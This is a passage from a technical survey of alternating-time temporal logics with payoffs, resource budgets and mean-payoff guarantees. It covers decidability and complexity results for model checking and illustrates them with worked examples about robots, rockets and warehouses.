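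This result holds even when the payoffs are only −1, 0 and 1, the guards compare utilities only with 0 and 1, and the formula contains no arithmetic. The two players also want the same thing and have no opponents. Restricting them to finite memory does not make the problem decidable, because a run that halts is finite and they only have to reproduce it. In 2013, Bulling and Goranko printed the formula as ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F *halt*, which would make player 2 an opponent with no reason to operate the second counter properly. The journal version puts both players in the coalition.

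### Testing for zero in the formula

The second version of the proof removes the tests from the guards. Every action is now available whatever the player's utility, so players can make false declarations. The formula has to exclude the plays in which they do:

⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩((v₁ ≥ 0 ∧ v₂ ≥ 0 ∧ (*test* → ((e₁ ↔ v₁ = 0) ∧ (e₂ ↔ v₂ = 0)))) U *halt*)

Here → means "if … then" and ↔ means "exactly when". The proposition *test* is true just after both players have made their declarations. At that point, e₁ is true if player 1 declared zero, and e₂ is true if player 2 did. The formula means that the players can reach *halt* without either utility becoming negative and without a false declaration on the way. A play with a false declaration may still reach *halt* but does not satisfy the objective. So this formula too is true exactly when the machine can halt.

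Undecidability requires tests on utilities, either in the guards or in the formula. Bulling and Goranko add, without giving details, that the simple formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F *halt* also leads to undecidability in games with no guards. This cannot be right as worded, because without guards or arithmetic in the formula, utilities have no effect and the only question is whether a finite graph contains a path to *halt*.

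The published theorem also seems to confuse proponents with opponents. It restricts the opponents to a simple class of strategies and lets the proponents' class be anything. The proof does the reverse, because it uses ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩, which makes both players proponents. The corollary that follows restricts the proponents, but its proof uses ¬⟨⟨⟩⟩G ¬*halt*, where the coalition is empty and both players are opponents. Exchanging the two labels makes each statement match its proof. The 2022 conference summary supports this reading, since Bulling and Goranko write there that the problem is undecidable if either the proponents or the opponents can use finite-memory strategies. The slip does not affect the main conclusion.

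### When payoffs are never negative

A game without negative payoffs cannot lower a counter in this way. For such games, Bulling and Goranko prove that model checking is decidable for QATL*₁, the version of the logic that compares utilities only with constants. The result covers formulas with nested ability operators and holds whether the players may use all strategies or only effective ones, which have a finite description.

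In the 2013 version, Bulling and Goranko explained that if utilities never fall, the truth value of every comparison with a constant eventually stops changing. Let K be the largest constant in the guards and the formula. Once an agent's utility exceeds K, it stays above K, so its comparisons with these constants never change again. An algorithm can then stop counting and record only "more than K".

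For example, suppose that one agent, a, can be at work or at home. It starts at work with 0 units. In each round at work, it can stay and earn 1 unit or go home and earn nothing, but it can go home only if it has at least 2 units. At home, it can stay or go back to work, and it earns nothing either way. The formula

⟨⟨a⟩⟩F (*home* ∧ v_a > 3)

means that a can get home with more than 3 units. The constants are 2 and 3, so K is 3. The algorithm needs to distinguish only five levels of utility, which are 0, 1, 2, 3 and "more than 3". With two states, this makes at most ten configurations, although the true configuration graph is infinite. The guard rules out being at home with 0 or 1, so only eight of the ten can occur.

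The usual ATL algorithm now works, starting from the configurations where the goal is true.

| Step | Configurations added |
|---|---|
| Start | home with more than 3 |
| 1 | work with more than 3 |
| 2 | work with 3 |
| 3 | work with 2, home with 3 |
| 4 | work with 1, home with 2 |
| 5 | work with 0 |

The initial configuration enters the set at step 5, so the formula is true. For more complicated formulas, the algorithm treats each comparison, such as v_a > 3, as a new proposition whose truth depends on the configuration. This reduces the problem to checking an ordinary ATL* formula on an ordinary finite game.

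The article does not give a running time, but the number of configurations can be large. If all n agents start with a utility of zero or more, each state can occur with up to (K + 2)ⁿ combinations of utilities, where K is the largest constant. With two states, three agents and K = 1,000, there can be up to about 2 billion configurations.

This shortcut can fail when payoffs are negative. If an agent recorded as having "more than 3" units loses one, it may have exactly 3 or still have more, and the record doesn't show which. If payoffs are never positive, the shortcut works in reverse, because a utility below every constant stays below them all.

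### The cover construction

The article's proof uses a more elaborate method, which Karp and Miller introduced in 1969 for systems of counters. Bulling and Goranko first choose a threshold κ greater than every constant in the guards and the formula. They then build the configuration graph step by step from the initial configuration, using exact utilities, and examine the path that led to each new configuration.

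Suppose the route returns to a state with some utilities higher than at an earlier visit and the rest unchanged. If every utility that rose was already above κ at that earlier visit, the construction replaces each of them with ω, a symbol that is greater than every integer and stays the same when a payoff is added to it. It does this because the agents could repeat the loop indefinitely, so these utilities have no upper limit. The resulting finite graph is the κ-cover.

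To see why it is finite, suppose it contained an infinite route with no repeated configuration. The game has finitely many states, so this route would visit some state infinitely often, with different utilities each time. Utilities never fall, so each one either stops changing or passes κ after a limited number of rises. Any that pass κ and keep rising must become ω, after which they no longer change. From some point on, the route would therefore visit that state with the same utilities each time, which contradicts the assumption.

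In the one-agent example, the smallest whole number allowed for κ is 4. With this value, the agent's utility at work takes the exact values 0 to 5 and then becomes ω at the next increase. At home, it can be 2, 3, 4, 5 or ω. The cover therefore has 12 configurations, compared with 8 for the simpler method, and both methods give the same answer.

Karp and Miller's method also applies to counters that can decrease, and determines whether a system can reach at least certain values. It works because, in the systems they studied, a higher counter never removes an option. This is no longer true with guards such as v = 0 or v ≤ 2, since an agent may lose an action when its accumulated payoff rises.

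### Comparing one player with another

The positive result does not extend to formulas that compare players' utilities. Bulling and Goranko point out that the problem is then undecidable again, even if all payoffs are zero or more. They add a dummy player and represent each counter as the difference between a real player's utility and the dummy's. This difference can fall even though neither utility does.

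One way to arrange the payoffs is to give the dummy 1 unit in every round:

| Change in player 1's counter | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to the dummy |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |

If v_d is the dummy's utility, the first counter is zero exactly when v₁ = v_d. A guard depends only on a player's own utility, so it cannot compare v₁ with v_d, but a formula can. It is enough to replace each 0 with v_d in the long formula from the second version of the proof.

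Recording a utility only as "more than K" fails here because two utilities may both be far above K while their order keeps changing. Boker and colleagues replace a comparison of two totals with a condition on a single new total, which accumulates their difference. The new total may need negative values even if the original totals did not.

### Limiting the strategies

Bulling and Goranko also suggest keeping negative payoffs and limiting the strategies instead. For fixed numbers m and n, both sides may use only effective strategies with at most m memory values and no constant greater than n in absolute value. Any given game has only finitely many such strategies. They conjecture that model checking is then decidable for formulas of QATL*₁ without nested ability operators, because the plays these strategies produce have "some regularity". In his 2024 slides, Goranko still refers to the article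 for its open problems and conjectures.

But the article's own reduction seems to refute the conjecture, at least if the algorithm has to work for every game. The halting problem is unsolvable even for machines that never have more than one possible next step. To imitate such a machine, player 1 declares zero if v₁ = 0 and positive if v₁ ≥ 1 whenever it has to make a declaration. The game's state determines how player 1 changes its counter when it has to. Player 2 follows the same rule for v₂. These strategies need no memory, and their only constants are 0 and 1.

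So even if m and n are both 1, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F *halt* is true exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm could list all the strategies, but it would still have to determine whether a particular pair ever reaches *halt*, which is the halting problem. The same argument counts against the article's suggestion that allowing only memoryless strategies may restore decidability, because a memoryless strategy can still use the current utilities as its memory.

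The conjecture does hold if strategies have at most m memory values and, like the guards, can depend only on the states. Each combination of strategies then produces a play whose states and actions eventually repeat in a loop. Every pass through the loop changes each utility by a fixed amount, so each comparison with a constant settles after enough passes. An algorithm can work out when this happens and check the finitely many combinations one by one.

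### Totals along a path

Boker and colleagues drew a similar boundary for systems without players. Their model is a finite graph without guards, in which each state has propositions and numerical values, and the values are added up along a path. Formulas can contain conditions on the total so far, such as Sum(v) ≥ 3, or on the average so far, such as Avg(v) ≥ 3. E and A before a temporal operator mean "on some path" and "on every path". In a game, these correspond to the coalition of all agents and the empty coalition.

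Model checking for formulas about accumulated payoffs is decidable if they use only the temporal operators EX, EF, AX and AG, but becomes undecidable if they can also use EG or EU. The standard temporal logics CTL and LTL contain these stronger operators or can express them, so model checking is undecidable for both when they are extended with conditions on accumulated payoffs.

The difference is whether the order of events matters. Suppose a system can repeatedly earn 5 units or pay 3, in any order. It can reach a total of exactly 1 if 5x − 3y = 1 has a solution in non-negative integers, such as x = 2 and y = 3. The order doesn't affect the final total, so for EF it is enough to count how often a path uses each edge of the graph and check that these edges join up into a path.

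Both conditions can be expressed in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition but without multiplication between variables. When one EF is nested inside another, the translation adds the edge counts of the two parts of the path. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that this arithmetic is decidable. Deciding it takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case, even for nondeterministic algorithms, and the known algorithm takes triply exponential time.

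With EG or EU, a formula can place a condition on the total at every step, so the order matters. Boker and colleagues use this to simulate a two-counter machine. At each test for zero, a path may take either branch, and the formula accepts only paths that always take the correct one. The proof is essentially the same as the second version for QATL*, which uses the until operator to check the branches.

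The positive result for EF does not carry over to coalitions with opponents, because an opponent can also do the checking. Suppose player 1 imitates the machine and makes the declarations for both counters. After each declaration, player 2 may either let the game continue or end it with a challenge, which leads to a state where nothing changes any more. Player 1's objective is to reach either *halt* or a challenge to a true declaration. If player 1 makes a false declaration, player 2 can challenge it and win. If all the declarations are true, player 2 does best never to challenge, and player 1 wins only if the machine halts. A formula of the form ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F can express this, even without guards.

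Averages so far cause no additional difficulty. Avg(v) ≥ c means the same as a total of at least zero after subtracting c from v at every step. In the decidable logic, one can require that at least 95% of a system's outputs so far have been correct and that its energy has never run out:

AG (Avg(*correct*) ≥ 0.95 ∧ Sum(*energy*) ≥ 0)

A formula can also limit the average waiting time between a request and its grant, which is the total waiting time divided by the number of requests. But if a formula can compare two such ratios, the problem becomes undecidable even with EF. This is because the equation Sum(z)/Sum(x) = Sum(y) defines multiplication, and arithmetic with both addition and multiplication is undecidable.

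Boker and colleagues show that the undecidability remains even if the model has no numbers, only true-or-false propositions, and a formula can refer to how often these have been true so far. They represent each change to a counter by two consecutive truth values of a proposition, with two trues for +1, one true and one false for 0, and two falses for −1. The counter is then zero when the proposition has been true exactly half the time.

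Long-run averages over an infinite path are easier to handle. LTL stays decidable when formulas can compare such averages with constants, because the average is the same wherever on the path one starts. For each combination of true and false average conditions, an algorithm can solve an ordinary LTL problem together with a problem about averages. In 2014, Boker and colleagues left open the case of systems with only one numerical variable and the case of operators for "on some path, eventually always" and "on some path, infinitely often".

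### A natural model or a decidable one

Bulling and Goranko knew that their framework was too general for model checking. They write that they designed it for "its naturalness and intended scope of applicability" and not to obtain decidability results. Logics for agents with limited resources are often designed for decidability instead, with restrictions on what agents can gain or spend. In many of them, for instance, the resources used or produced depend only on the actions of the coalition or of each agent separately.

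That restriction would exclude the example with three robots that share a charger. The example with three linked games would also be hard to keep, because its rule that a player with exactly zero must cooperate is a test for zero. The features that cause undecidability are thus ordinary, and a framework without them could not describe some simple situations.

A user of the full framework has to prove each formula by hand, which is easy to get wrong. A model checker could have caught the article's mistake about whether robots b and c can force a return to base.

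In many applications, the choice is less stark. Goranko notes that model checking remains decidable if each agent's utility has an upper and a lower limit and the guards depend only on the state, or if agents can only use up or redistribute resources that never become negative. Either way, there are finitely many configurations. Real batteries, for example, have a maximum charge. If each robot could hold at most 10 units and any excess were lost, the robot game would have at most 2,662 configurations, and an ordinary ATL* model checker could search them all without any change to the guards. Money has no natural maximum, so such a limit is a real restriction for questions about wealth.

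## Acting within a budget

Logics with budgets are less general than QATL* so that an algorithm can check their formulas. Payoffs are treated as resources, such as fuel, money or battery charge, that actions use up or produce. The ability operator limits how much a coalition may use. Formulas can't compare two agents' totals or test whether a total is exactly zero.

In 2010, Alechina, Logan, Nguyen and Rakib introduced resource-bounded ATL (RB-ATL), in which actions only consume resources. *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2015) describes an extension, RB±ATL, in which actions can also produce resources.

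### A budget in the operator

A model of RB±ATL is a concurrent game model with a fixed list of resource types. At each state, every action of every agent consumes or produces a whole number of units of each resource. Each agent always has an idle action, which does neither. A budget b gives a starting amount for each resource, which may be infinite. With the budget written after a colon, the grammar is

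φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨C : b⟩⟩X φ | ⟨⟨C : b⟩⟩G φ | ⟨⟨C : b⟩⟩(φ U φ)

The members of C share a stock of resources, which starts at b. In each round the stock changes by the sum of what their own actions produce and consume, and the opponents' actions do not affect it. A strategy keeps within the budget if no resource in the stock ever falls below zero, whatever the opponents do. The formula ⟨⟨C : b⟩⟩γ is true at a state if C has a joint strategy that keeps within b and makes γ true on every play the opponents can bring about. If every amount in b is infinite, ⟨⟨C : b⟩⟩ is the ordinary ability operator of ATL.

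The limit applies in every round. A coalition cannot overspend and repay the debt later, but it can earn first and then spend more than it started with.

Alechina and colleagues give an abstract example with two agents and two resources, which we can think of as fuel and ore. At a depot, agent 1 can refine 1 unit of ore into 2 units of fuel, which moves the game to a launch pad. There, agent 1 can launch a rocket using 5 units of fuel, or agent 2 can mine, which uses 1 unit of fuel, yields 1 unit of ore and returns the game to the depot.

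Agent 1 can force a launch alone if it starts with 3 units of fuel and 1 of ore, because refining the ore brings its fuel to 5, which is enough to launch. If it starts with 2 units of fuel and 1 of ore, it reaches only 4 and cannot force a launch. Agent 2 might mine more ore, but that ore would not belong to agent 1's coalition.

Together, the two agents need no fuel at the start, only 1 unit of ore:

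| Round | Action | Fuel | Ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | refine | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | mine | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | refine | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | mine | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | refine | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | mine | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | refine | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | launch | 0 | 0 |

The agents mine on their first three visits to the pad and launch on the fourth, so a strategy that depends only on the current state would not work. RB±ATL differs from ATL in this respect, even though RB±ATL formulas contain no arithmetic beyond the budget.

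Budgets can also differ within one formula. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Resource-Bounded Logics*, give this example about two spacecraft:

⟨⟨a, b : 100⟩⟩(⟨⟨a, b : 0⟩⟩X *abort* U ⟨⟨a : 0⟩⟩G *orbit*)

It means that 100 units of energy are enough for a and b to reach a point from which a can stay in orbit forever without using more energy, and that until then they can always abort the mission without using any.

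### Spending only, or earning too

If actions only consume resources, a coalition with a finite budget can have only finitely many different stocks. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2017) report in *The virtues of idleness* that model checking for RB-ATL takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the formula but exponential in the number of resource types. With a single resource, it is no harder than for ATL. Extra resources never reduce what a coalition can achieve, so with one resource, the smallest sufficient budget at each state determines which budgets suffice there. With several resources, a coalition may be able to use more of one and less of another, so a state can have many minimal budgets.

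A limit on what agents can hold has a similar effect. In *On the (Un-)Decidability of Model Checking Resource-Bounded Agents* (2010), Bulling and Farwer showed that model checking is decidable for all the logics they considered if agents' resources stay below a fixed bound, or if agents have to discard anything above it.

Production without a limit makes the number of possible stocks infinite. RB±ATL is nevertheless decidable, and the algorithm of Alechina and colleagues from 2015 shows why. It searches through the coalition's possible actions and, for each one, all the opponents' replies, while keeping track of the stock. When a branch returns to a state it has visited before, the algorithm compares the two stocks. For an objective such as F *goal*, there are two important cases:

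- If no resource has increased, the loop was pointless, and the algorithm abandons the branch.
- If some resource has increased and none has decreased, the coalition could repeat the loop as often as it likes. The algorithm replaces the amount of each increased resource with ∞.

In the rocket example, the agents start at the depot with 0 fuel and 1 ore and return after two rounds with 1 fuel and 1 ore. The algorithm sets the fuel to ∞, and after one more refining step it finds that the agents can launch. It does not have to work out how many trips they need.

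For an objective such as G *safe*, a loop succeeds if it leaves the coalition with at least as much of every resource as it had before, since the coalition can repeat it forever. A loop that consumes some resource and produces none can't be part of a successful strategy.

Dickson's lemma guarantees that the search ends. In any infinite sequence of lists of natural numbers, all of the same length, some list is at least as large as an earlier one in every position. Every infinite branch therefore returns to some earlier state with at least as much of every resource as before.

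The method is related to the Karp and Miller construction and also requires that a larger stock never removes an option. RB±ATL satisfies this condition because a budget, unlike the guards of QATL*, can only rule out actions that require more resources than the coalition has.

In 2018, Alechina and colleagues proved that model checking for RB±ATL, though decidable, is 2EXPTIME-complete, compared with P-complete for ATL. They also defined RB±ATL*, which allows any combination of temporal operators after the ability operator. Its model checking problem is 2EXPTIME-complete too, as it already is for ATL* without resources. Adding budgets therefore raises the complexity class of model checking for ATL but not for ATL*.

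The method can find budgets as well as test them. If a formula has variables in place of the amounts, an algorithm can compute exactly which values make it true. The result is a combination of conditions such as x ≥ 3, which may be extremely long.

### Opponents with budgets of their own

In RB±ATL, the opponents always have enough resources for every action. Bulling and Farwer's resource agent logic, or RAL, lets a formula specify which agents have limited resources, including opponents. It also has two kinds of ability operator, one that gives the agents a new budget and one that makes them continue with the resources they have left.

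*The virtues of idleness* illustrates these choices with a robot and its environment. In the version of RAL used there, each agent draws on its own resources to act and cannot share them. The robot's goal is to get into position and stay there, sending data to its base. Each move uses 2 units of its energy. One move is enough unless the environment obstructs it, in which case the robot needs a second. The environment uses 1 unit to obstruct. Once in position, the robot can alternate forever between sending, which uses 1 unit, and charging, which produces 1. If it idles there, it slides back to the start.

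The energy the robot needs depends on how the formula treats budgets:

| | Robot continues with what is left | Robot gets a new budget on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| **Environment has no energy** | 3 | 2, then 1 |
| **Environment has no limit** | 5 | 4, then 1 |

If the environment has no energy and budgets carry over, a robot that starts with 3 units arrives with 1 and can start sending. If it starts with only 2, it arrives with none and can neither send nor stay in position.

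Limiting the opponents' resources seems realistic, but it makes model checking undecidable. The proof again simulates a two-counter machine. Agent 1's resources represent the counters, and agent 2 has to copy every change, so both always hold the same amounts. When agent 1 declares that a counter is zero, agent 2 may try a test action that uses 1 unit of the corresponding resource and leads to a state where agent 1 loses. Agent 2 can take this action only if the declaration is false, because otherwise it has none of that resource. An opponent without a limit could always take it, and would punish true declarations as well.

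If agent 2 cheats by idling when it should copy a change, the construction sends the game to a state where agent 1 wins. Alechina and colleagues used this approach to prove that the problem is undecidable with two agents and two resource types, or with four agents and one resource type, even if every budget inside the formula is new.

### New budgets and leftovers

Suppose now that only the coalition has limited resources. If every ability operator comes with a new budget, the truth of an inner formula depends only on the state, so the algorithm can compute once the states where it is true and then treat it as an ordinary proposition. If the coalition must continue with what is left of its budget, the truth of the inner formula also depends on the amount left, which may take infinitely many values.

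This alone would not rule out an algorithm, but negation does. Let ↓ stand for "what is left". The formula ¬⟨⟨1 : ↓⟩⟩X *fail* means that agent 1 cannot get to a certain state in the next round. If the only way there is an action that costs 1 unit, the formula is true exactly when agent 1 has none. It is a test for zero, so a formula of the form

⟨⟨1 : 0⟩⟩((¬⟨⟨1 : ↓⟩⟩X *fail*) U *halt*)

can express that a two-counter machine halts. Model checking is undecidable even with one agent and two resource types, or with two agents and one type.

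Alechina and colleagues recovered decidability by forbidding negation in front of anything that contains an ability operator. What remains is still useful. One of their examples is

⟨⟨1, 2 : b⟩⟩F (*rob* ∧ ⟨⟨1 : ↓⟩⟩F *escape*)

which means that two agents can rob a bank, after which agent 1 can escape alone with its remaining resources. Having more resources can make such a formula true but never false, so the method of looking for productive loops works again. The algorithm does have to remember which stocks the agents could have built up before the inner formula begins.

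### The option of doing nothing

Both decidable versions of RAL need the idle action. The table summarises the results in *The virtues of idleness* for models where agents can produce unlimited resources.

| Who has a limit | Budgets in nested formulas | With idle action | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition and opponents | new or left over | undecidable | undecidable |
| Coalition only | left over | undecidable | undecidable |
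| Coalition only | left over, no negated abilities | decidable | undecidable |
| Coalition only | always new | decidable | undecidable |

An idle action, which leaves resources unchanged, matters so much because of how RAL treats an agent that runs out of resources. Without an idle action, an agent may reach a state where it lacks the resources for any action, and the play stops. The version of RAL in the table considers only infinite plays, so a strategy that leads to a dead end has fewer plays on which it must succeed. If all its plays stop, it achieves every objective.

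Dead ends provide another way to test whether a counter is zero. When agent 1 declares that a counter is zero, agent 2 can challenge it to spend 1 unit. If agent 1 has a unit, it must spend it, and the game enters an error state. If it has none, the play stops and no longer counts. A challenge therefore harms agent 1 only if the declaration was false. In games with an idle action, agent 1 can always continue, so agent 2 could use challenges to disrupt a correct simulation.

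In RB±ATL, by contrast, a strategy that might run out of resources does not count as keeping within the budget, so the coalition may not use it. Alechina and colleagues showed in 2018 that with this definition even RB±ATL* remains decidable without an idle action, and is still in 2EXPTIME. The undecidability in the last two rows of the table therefore comes from ignoring plays that stop. Adding an idle action restores decidability because no play then has to stop.

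The idle action also guarantees that a larger coalition can do at least as much as a smaller one on the same budget, since the extra members can idle. Without it, a new member might have to use up the group's resources.

### Fewer agents, fewer resources

The high complexity of RB±ATL comes from combining several resources with opponents. To prove the upper bound, Alechina and colleagues translated the problem into one about vector addition systems with states, which are finite graphs with counters that can go up and down but never below zero, and that cannot be tested for zero. In the alternating version, some steps change the counters and others split the run into several branches, all of which must succeed. The coalition's actions become steps that change the counters, and the opponents' replies become branches. With one agent there are no opponents, so there are no branches.

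The following table uses two more complexity classes. EXPTIME allows single exponential time, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. In the sequence PSPACE, EXPTIME, EXPSPACE, 2EXPTIME, each class contains the one before it.

| Resource types | One agent | Two or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P-complete | in PSPACE |
| 2 or 3 | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME |
| a fixed number, at least 4 | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
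| no fixed limit | EXPSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class. *Resource-bounded ATL* (Belardinelli and Demri, 2019) proves the P-complete case. It also corrects part of the 2018 paper, where Alechina and colleagues stated that a single resource already makes the problem NP-hard. They relied on the claim that deciding whether a one-counter system can reach a given state is NP-complete, but Belardinelli and Demri solve that problem in polynomial time.

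Belardinelli and Demri's example for this case is a rover with two modes. In one it moves, using 1 unit of energy per round, and in the other it gains 1 unit per round from a solar panel. Switching modes costs 1 unit. They express the requirement that, whatever the rover has done so far, it can start moving again with a budget of b. Even b = 0 is enough, because a stationary rover can charge for one round and then switch. If it could not charge, it would need 1 unit.

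The problem is harder for a slightly richer language. *Strategic Reasoning with a Bounded Number of Resources* (Belardinelli and Demri, 2021) allows a single ability operator to cover several simple objectives combined with "and", "or" and "not", such as F *sample* ∧ G *safe*. For one agent and one resource, the problem is then complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a subroutine that answers NP questions instantly. For any number of agents and a fixed number of resources, it is in EXPTIME.

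Another way to reduce the complexity is to require every action to use up some of one particular resource, such as a battery that cannot be recharged. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) studies such systems, in which agents may still produce other resources. Even idling drains the battery, so its charge limits the number of rounds. Model checking for this version of RB±ATL is in PSPACE if budgets are written in unary, so that a budget of 100 takes 100 symbols rather than three digits.

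### Whose actions set the cost

In RB±ATL, the resources an action consumes or produces depend on the state and on the agent who chooses it. An opponent can make a task longer, as the environment does when it obstructs the robot, but it cannot change how much an action consumes or take anything out of the coalition's stock. In the games of QATL*, each agent's payoff depends on what everyone does. For example, when robot a plugs into the charger shared by the three robots at the same time as robot b, it halves the energy that b receives.

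Some budget logics are closer to this. In *Model Checking Resource Bounded Systems with Shared Resources* (2015), the agents draw on common resources, so what one agent uses is no longer available to the others.

One can also imitate joint payoffs in RB±ATL by adding a state after each joint action, where each agent's only action has a cost or gain equal to its payoff. Agents must not be able to idle in this state, because they could then avoid a negative payoff. The 2018 result allows for this, since it covers models without idle actions.

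Even so, budgets cannot express the charger example, in which a robot may recharge only if it has at most 2 units. A budget can stop an agent from acting when it has too little, but not when it has too much. Adding upper limits would bring back the test for zero, and therefore undecidability.

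## Guaranteeing a long-run average together with a goal

A budget suits a task that ends or a stock that must never run out. For a system that runs indefinitely, such as a warehouse or a web server, people often care more about a rate, like deliveries per hour or energy per request. Game theorists model rates with the mean payoff, which is the long-run average payoff per step of an infinite play.

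### Long-run averages

If an agent receives the payoffs r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its running average after n steps is (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n. If the running averages approach a limit, that limit is the mean payoff, but they may never do so. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit in the first round, nothing in the next two, 1 unit in each of the next four, nothing in the next eight, and so on, with each phase twice as long as the one before. Its running average is 1/3 after 3 rounds, 5/7 after 7, 1/3 again after 15, and it continues to swing between 1/3 and about 2/3 forever. The usual definition therefore takes the lower limit:

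mp = lim inf (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n as n → ∞

In the example, this is 1/3. The running average eventually stays above any number smaller than the mean payoff, so the mean payoff is suitable for guarantees.

A finite beginning of a play has no effect on the mean payoff. Changing the first k payoffs by a total of D changes the running average after n steps by D/n, which tends to zero. For example, an agent that loses 1,000 units in the first round and earns 1 unit in every later round has a negative total after 1,000 rounds. After a million rounds its running average is about 0.999, and its mean payoff is exactly 1.

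### The logic ATL\*mp

In August 2026, Muhammad Najib introduced ATL\*mp in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*. Its models are concurrent game models in which each state has one or more integer weights, one for each dimension. A dimension can represent one agent's payoff or a property of the whole system, such as throughput. Weights belong to states, not to joint actions, but a state can record the joint action that led to it and have the corresponding payoff as its weight.

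With the payoff condition Λ written after a colon, the grammar is

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨C : Λ⟩⟩γ

γ ::= φ | ¬γ | γ ∧ γ | X γ | γ U γ

Λ ::= ⊤ | mpⱼ ≥ q | Λ ∧ Λ

where ⊤ is always true, j is a dimension and q is a fraction. F and G are abbreviations, as in ATL\*. The formula ⟨⟨C : Λ⟩⟩γ is true at a state if C has a single joint strategy that makes both γ and Λ true on every play the opponents can bring about. If Λ is ⊤, this is the ordinary ability operator, so ATL\*mp contains ATL\*. If γ is ⊤, the formula concerns only the averages.

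Najib attaches the thresholds to the operator because putting them under temporal operators would add nothing. A finite beginning doesn't affect a play's long-run average, so F (mp₁ ≥ q), G (mp₁ ≥ q) and mp₁ ≥ q are true of exactly the same plays.

A condition can join several lower bounds with "and", but not with "or". With "or", a coalition might meet one bound against some opponents and the other bound against others, without being able to guarantee either. To limit a cost, one adds a dimension with the cost as a negative weight. For example, requiring a mean payoff of at least −5 in that dimension keeps the limit superior of the average cost at 5 or less.

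### Why two separate abilities are not enough

As with staying happy and getting rich in QATL\*, an agent may be able to achieve a goal and an average separately but not together. Najib proves this with a game that has one agent and three states:

| State | *safe* | Weight | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | true | 0 | shelter or mine, as the agent chooses |
| shelter | true | 0 | shelter |
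| mine | false | 1 | mine |

The agent can stay safe forever by going to the shelter, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G *safe* is true at the start. It can achieve a mean payoff of 1 by going to the mine, so ⟨⟨1 : mp₁ ≥ 1⟩⟩⊤ is true as well. But these are the only two plays. The first has a mean payoff of 0 and the second is unsafe from the second state on. Hence

⟨⟨1 : mp₁ ≥ 1⟩⟩G *safe*

is false. There is no opponent here and memory would not help, so the conflict is entirely between the two objectives.

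### Two robots in a warehouse

In Najib's main example, two robots together carry pallets too large for one. The pallets come from a left and a right loading bay, which serve different production lines. A third agent represents other traffic and can block the aisle.

| State | Weight for left line | Weight for right line |
|---|---|---|
| staging | 0 | 0 |
| left delivery | 4 | 0 |
| right delivery | 0 | 4 |
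| recovery | −1 | −1 |

At staging, each robot chooses a bay while the traffic either blocks the aisle or leaves it clear. If the robots choose the same bay and the aisle is clear, they make the delivery and then return to staging. Otherwise the system goes into recovery, where a safety controller keeps the aisle clear so the robots can make a delivery as soon as they agree on a bay.

The robots have to serve both lines infinitely often and guarantee each an average of at least q:

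⟨⟨1,2 : mp₁ ≥ q ∧ mp₂ ≥ q⟩⟩(GF *left* ∧ GF *right*)

Suppose the robots always agree, alternate between the bays and, after a blockage, try the same bay again. They need one bit of memory to record which bay they served last. A cycle consists of one delivery from each bay, and the traffic can block the robots at most twice per cycle.

| Blockages in the cycle | Steps | Total for each line | Average |
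|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 1/3 |

In the last case the play is staging, recovery, left, staging, recovery, right, so each line gains 4 units and loses 2 in six steps. Every cycle takes at most six steps and gives each line an average of at least 1/3, so each line's mean payoff is at least 1/3 however the traffic behaves.

The robots can't guarantee a mean payoff above 1/3 on both lines. Suppose the traffic blocks the aisle at every visit to staging. Each delivery then takes at least three steps, namely staging, recovery and the delivery itself. When the weights of the two lines are added, a delivery contributes 4 and a visit to recovery subtracts 2, so the robots gain at most 2 per delivery. The mean payoff of the combined weights is therefore at most 2/3. The sum of the two separate mean payoffs cannot exceed the combined one, so they cannot both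 be above 1/3.

The robots can favour one line at the expense of the other. If they make two left deliveries for each right one and the traffic always blocks them, a cycle takes nine steps. The left line gains 8 − 3 = 5 and the right line 4 − 3 = 1, so their averages are 5/9 and 1/9, which again add up to 2/3. Less frequent blocking raises both averages.

### Synthesis with performance guarantees

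In synthesis, engineers specify what a system should do and an algorithm constructs a controller for it. The coalition C consists of the controlled components, and everything else is the environment. A temporal specification alone often allows very poor controllers. For example, "serve both lines infinitely often" allows a million wasted steps between deliveries. In 2009, Bloem, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann combined temporal specifications with quantitative objectives for two-player turn-based games. ATL\*mp extends this to simultaneous moves, any coalition and nested abilities.

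A model checker can also estimate the best average a coalition can guarantee in one dimension. If the weights lie between −4 and 4, so does this average. The checker first tests a threshold of 0, then 2 or −2 depending on the result, and continues halving the range. Thirteen tests narrow the range from 8 units to less than 0.001.

Dimensions that combine several agents' payoffs can express different ideas of fairness. Suppose some service robots receive payments for their work. A formula can require each robot's average payment to be at least q, or it can add a dimension for the sum of their payments and set a threshold only for that. The second version lets high pay for one robot make up for low pay for another.

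Lower averages also make the two versions differ in a less obvious way. Suppose two robots take turns being paid 1 unit per round, in phases that double in length. Each has a lower average of 1/3, although together they receive 1 unit in every round.

Adding a dimension with the negated sum of all payments can also limit the operator's spending, but only its long-run rate. A controller that spent a million units on the first day would still satisfy the formula if its later spending was low enough.

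### From a formula to a game

Najib's model-checking algorithm has four steps.

First, it evaluates the innermost ability formulas and replaces each with a new proposition that is true at the same states. This works because the truth of an inner formula depends only on the state, as it does with operators that always come with a new budget.

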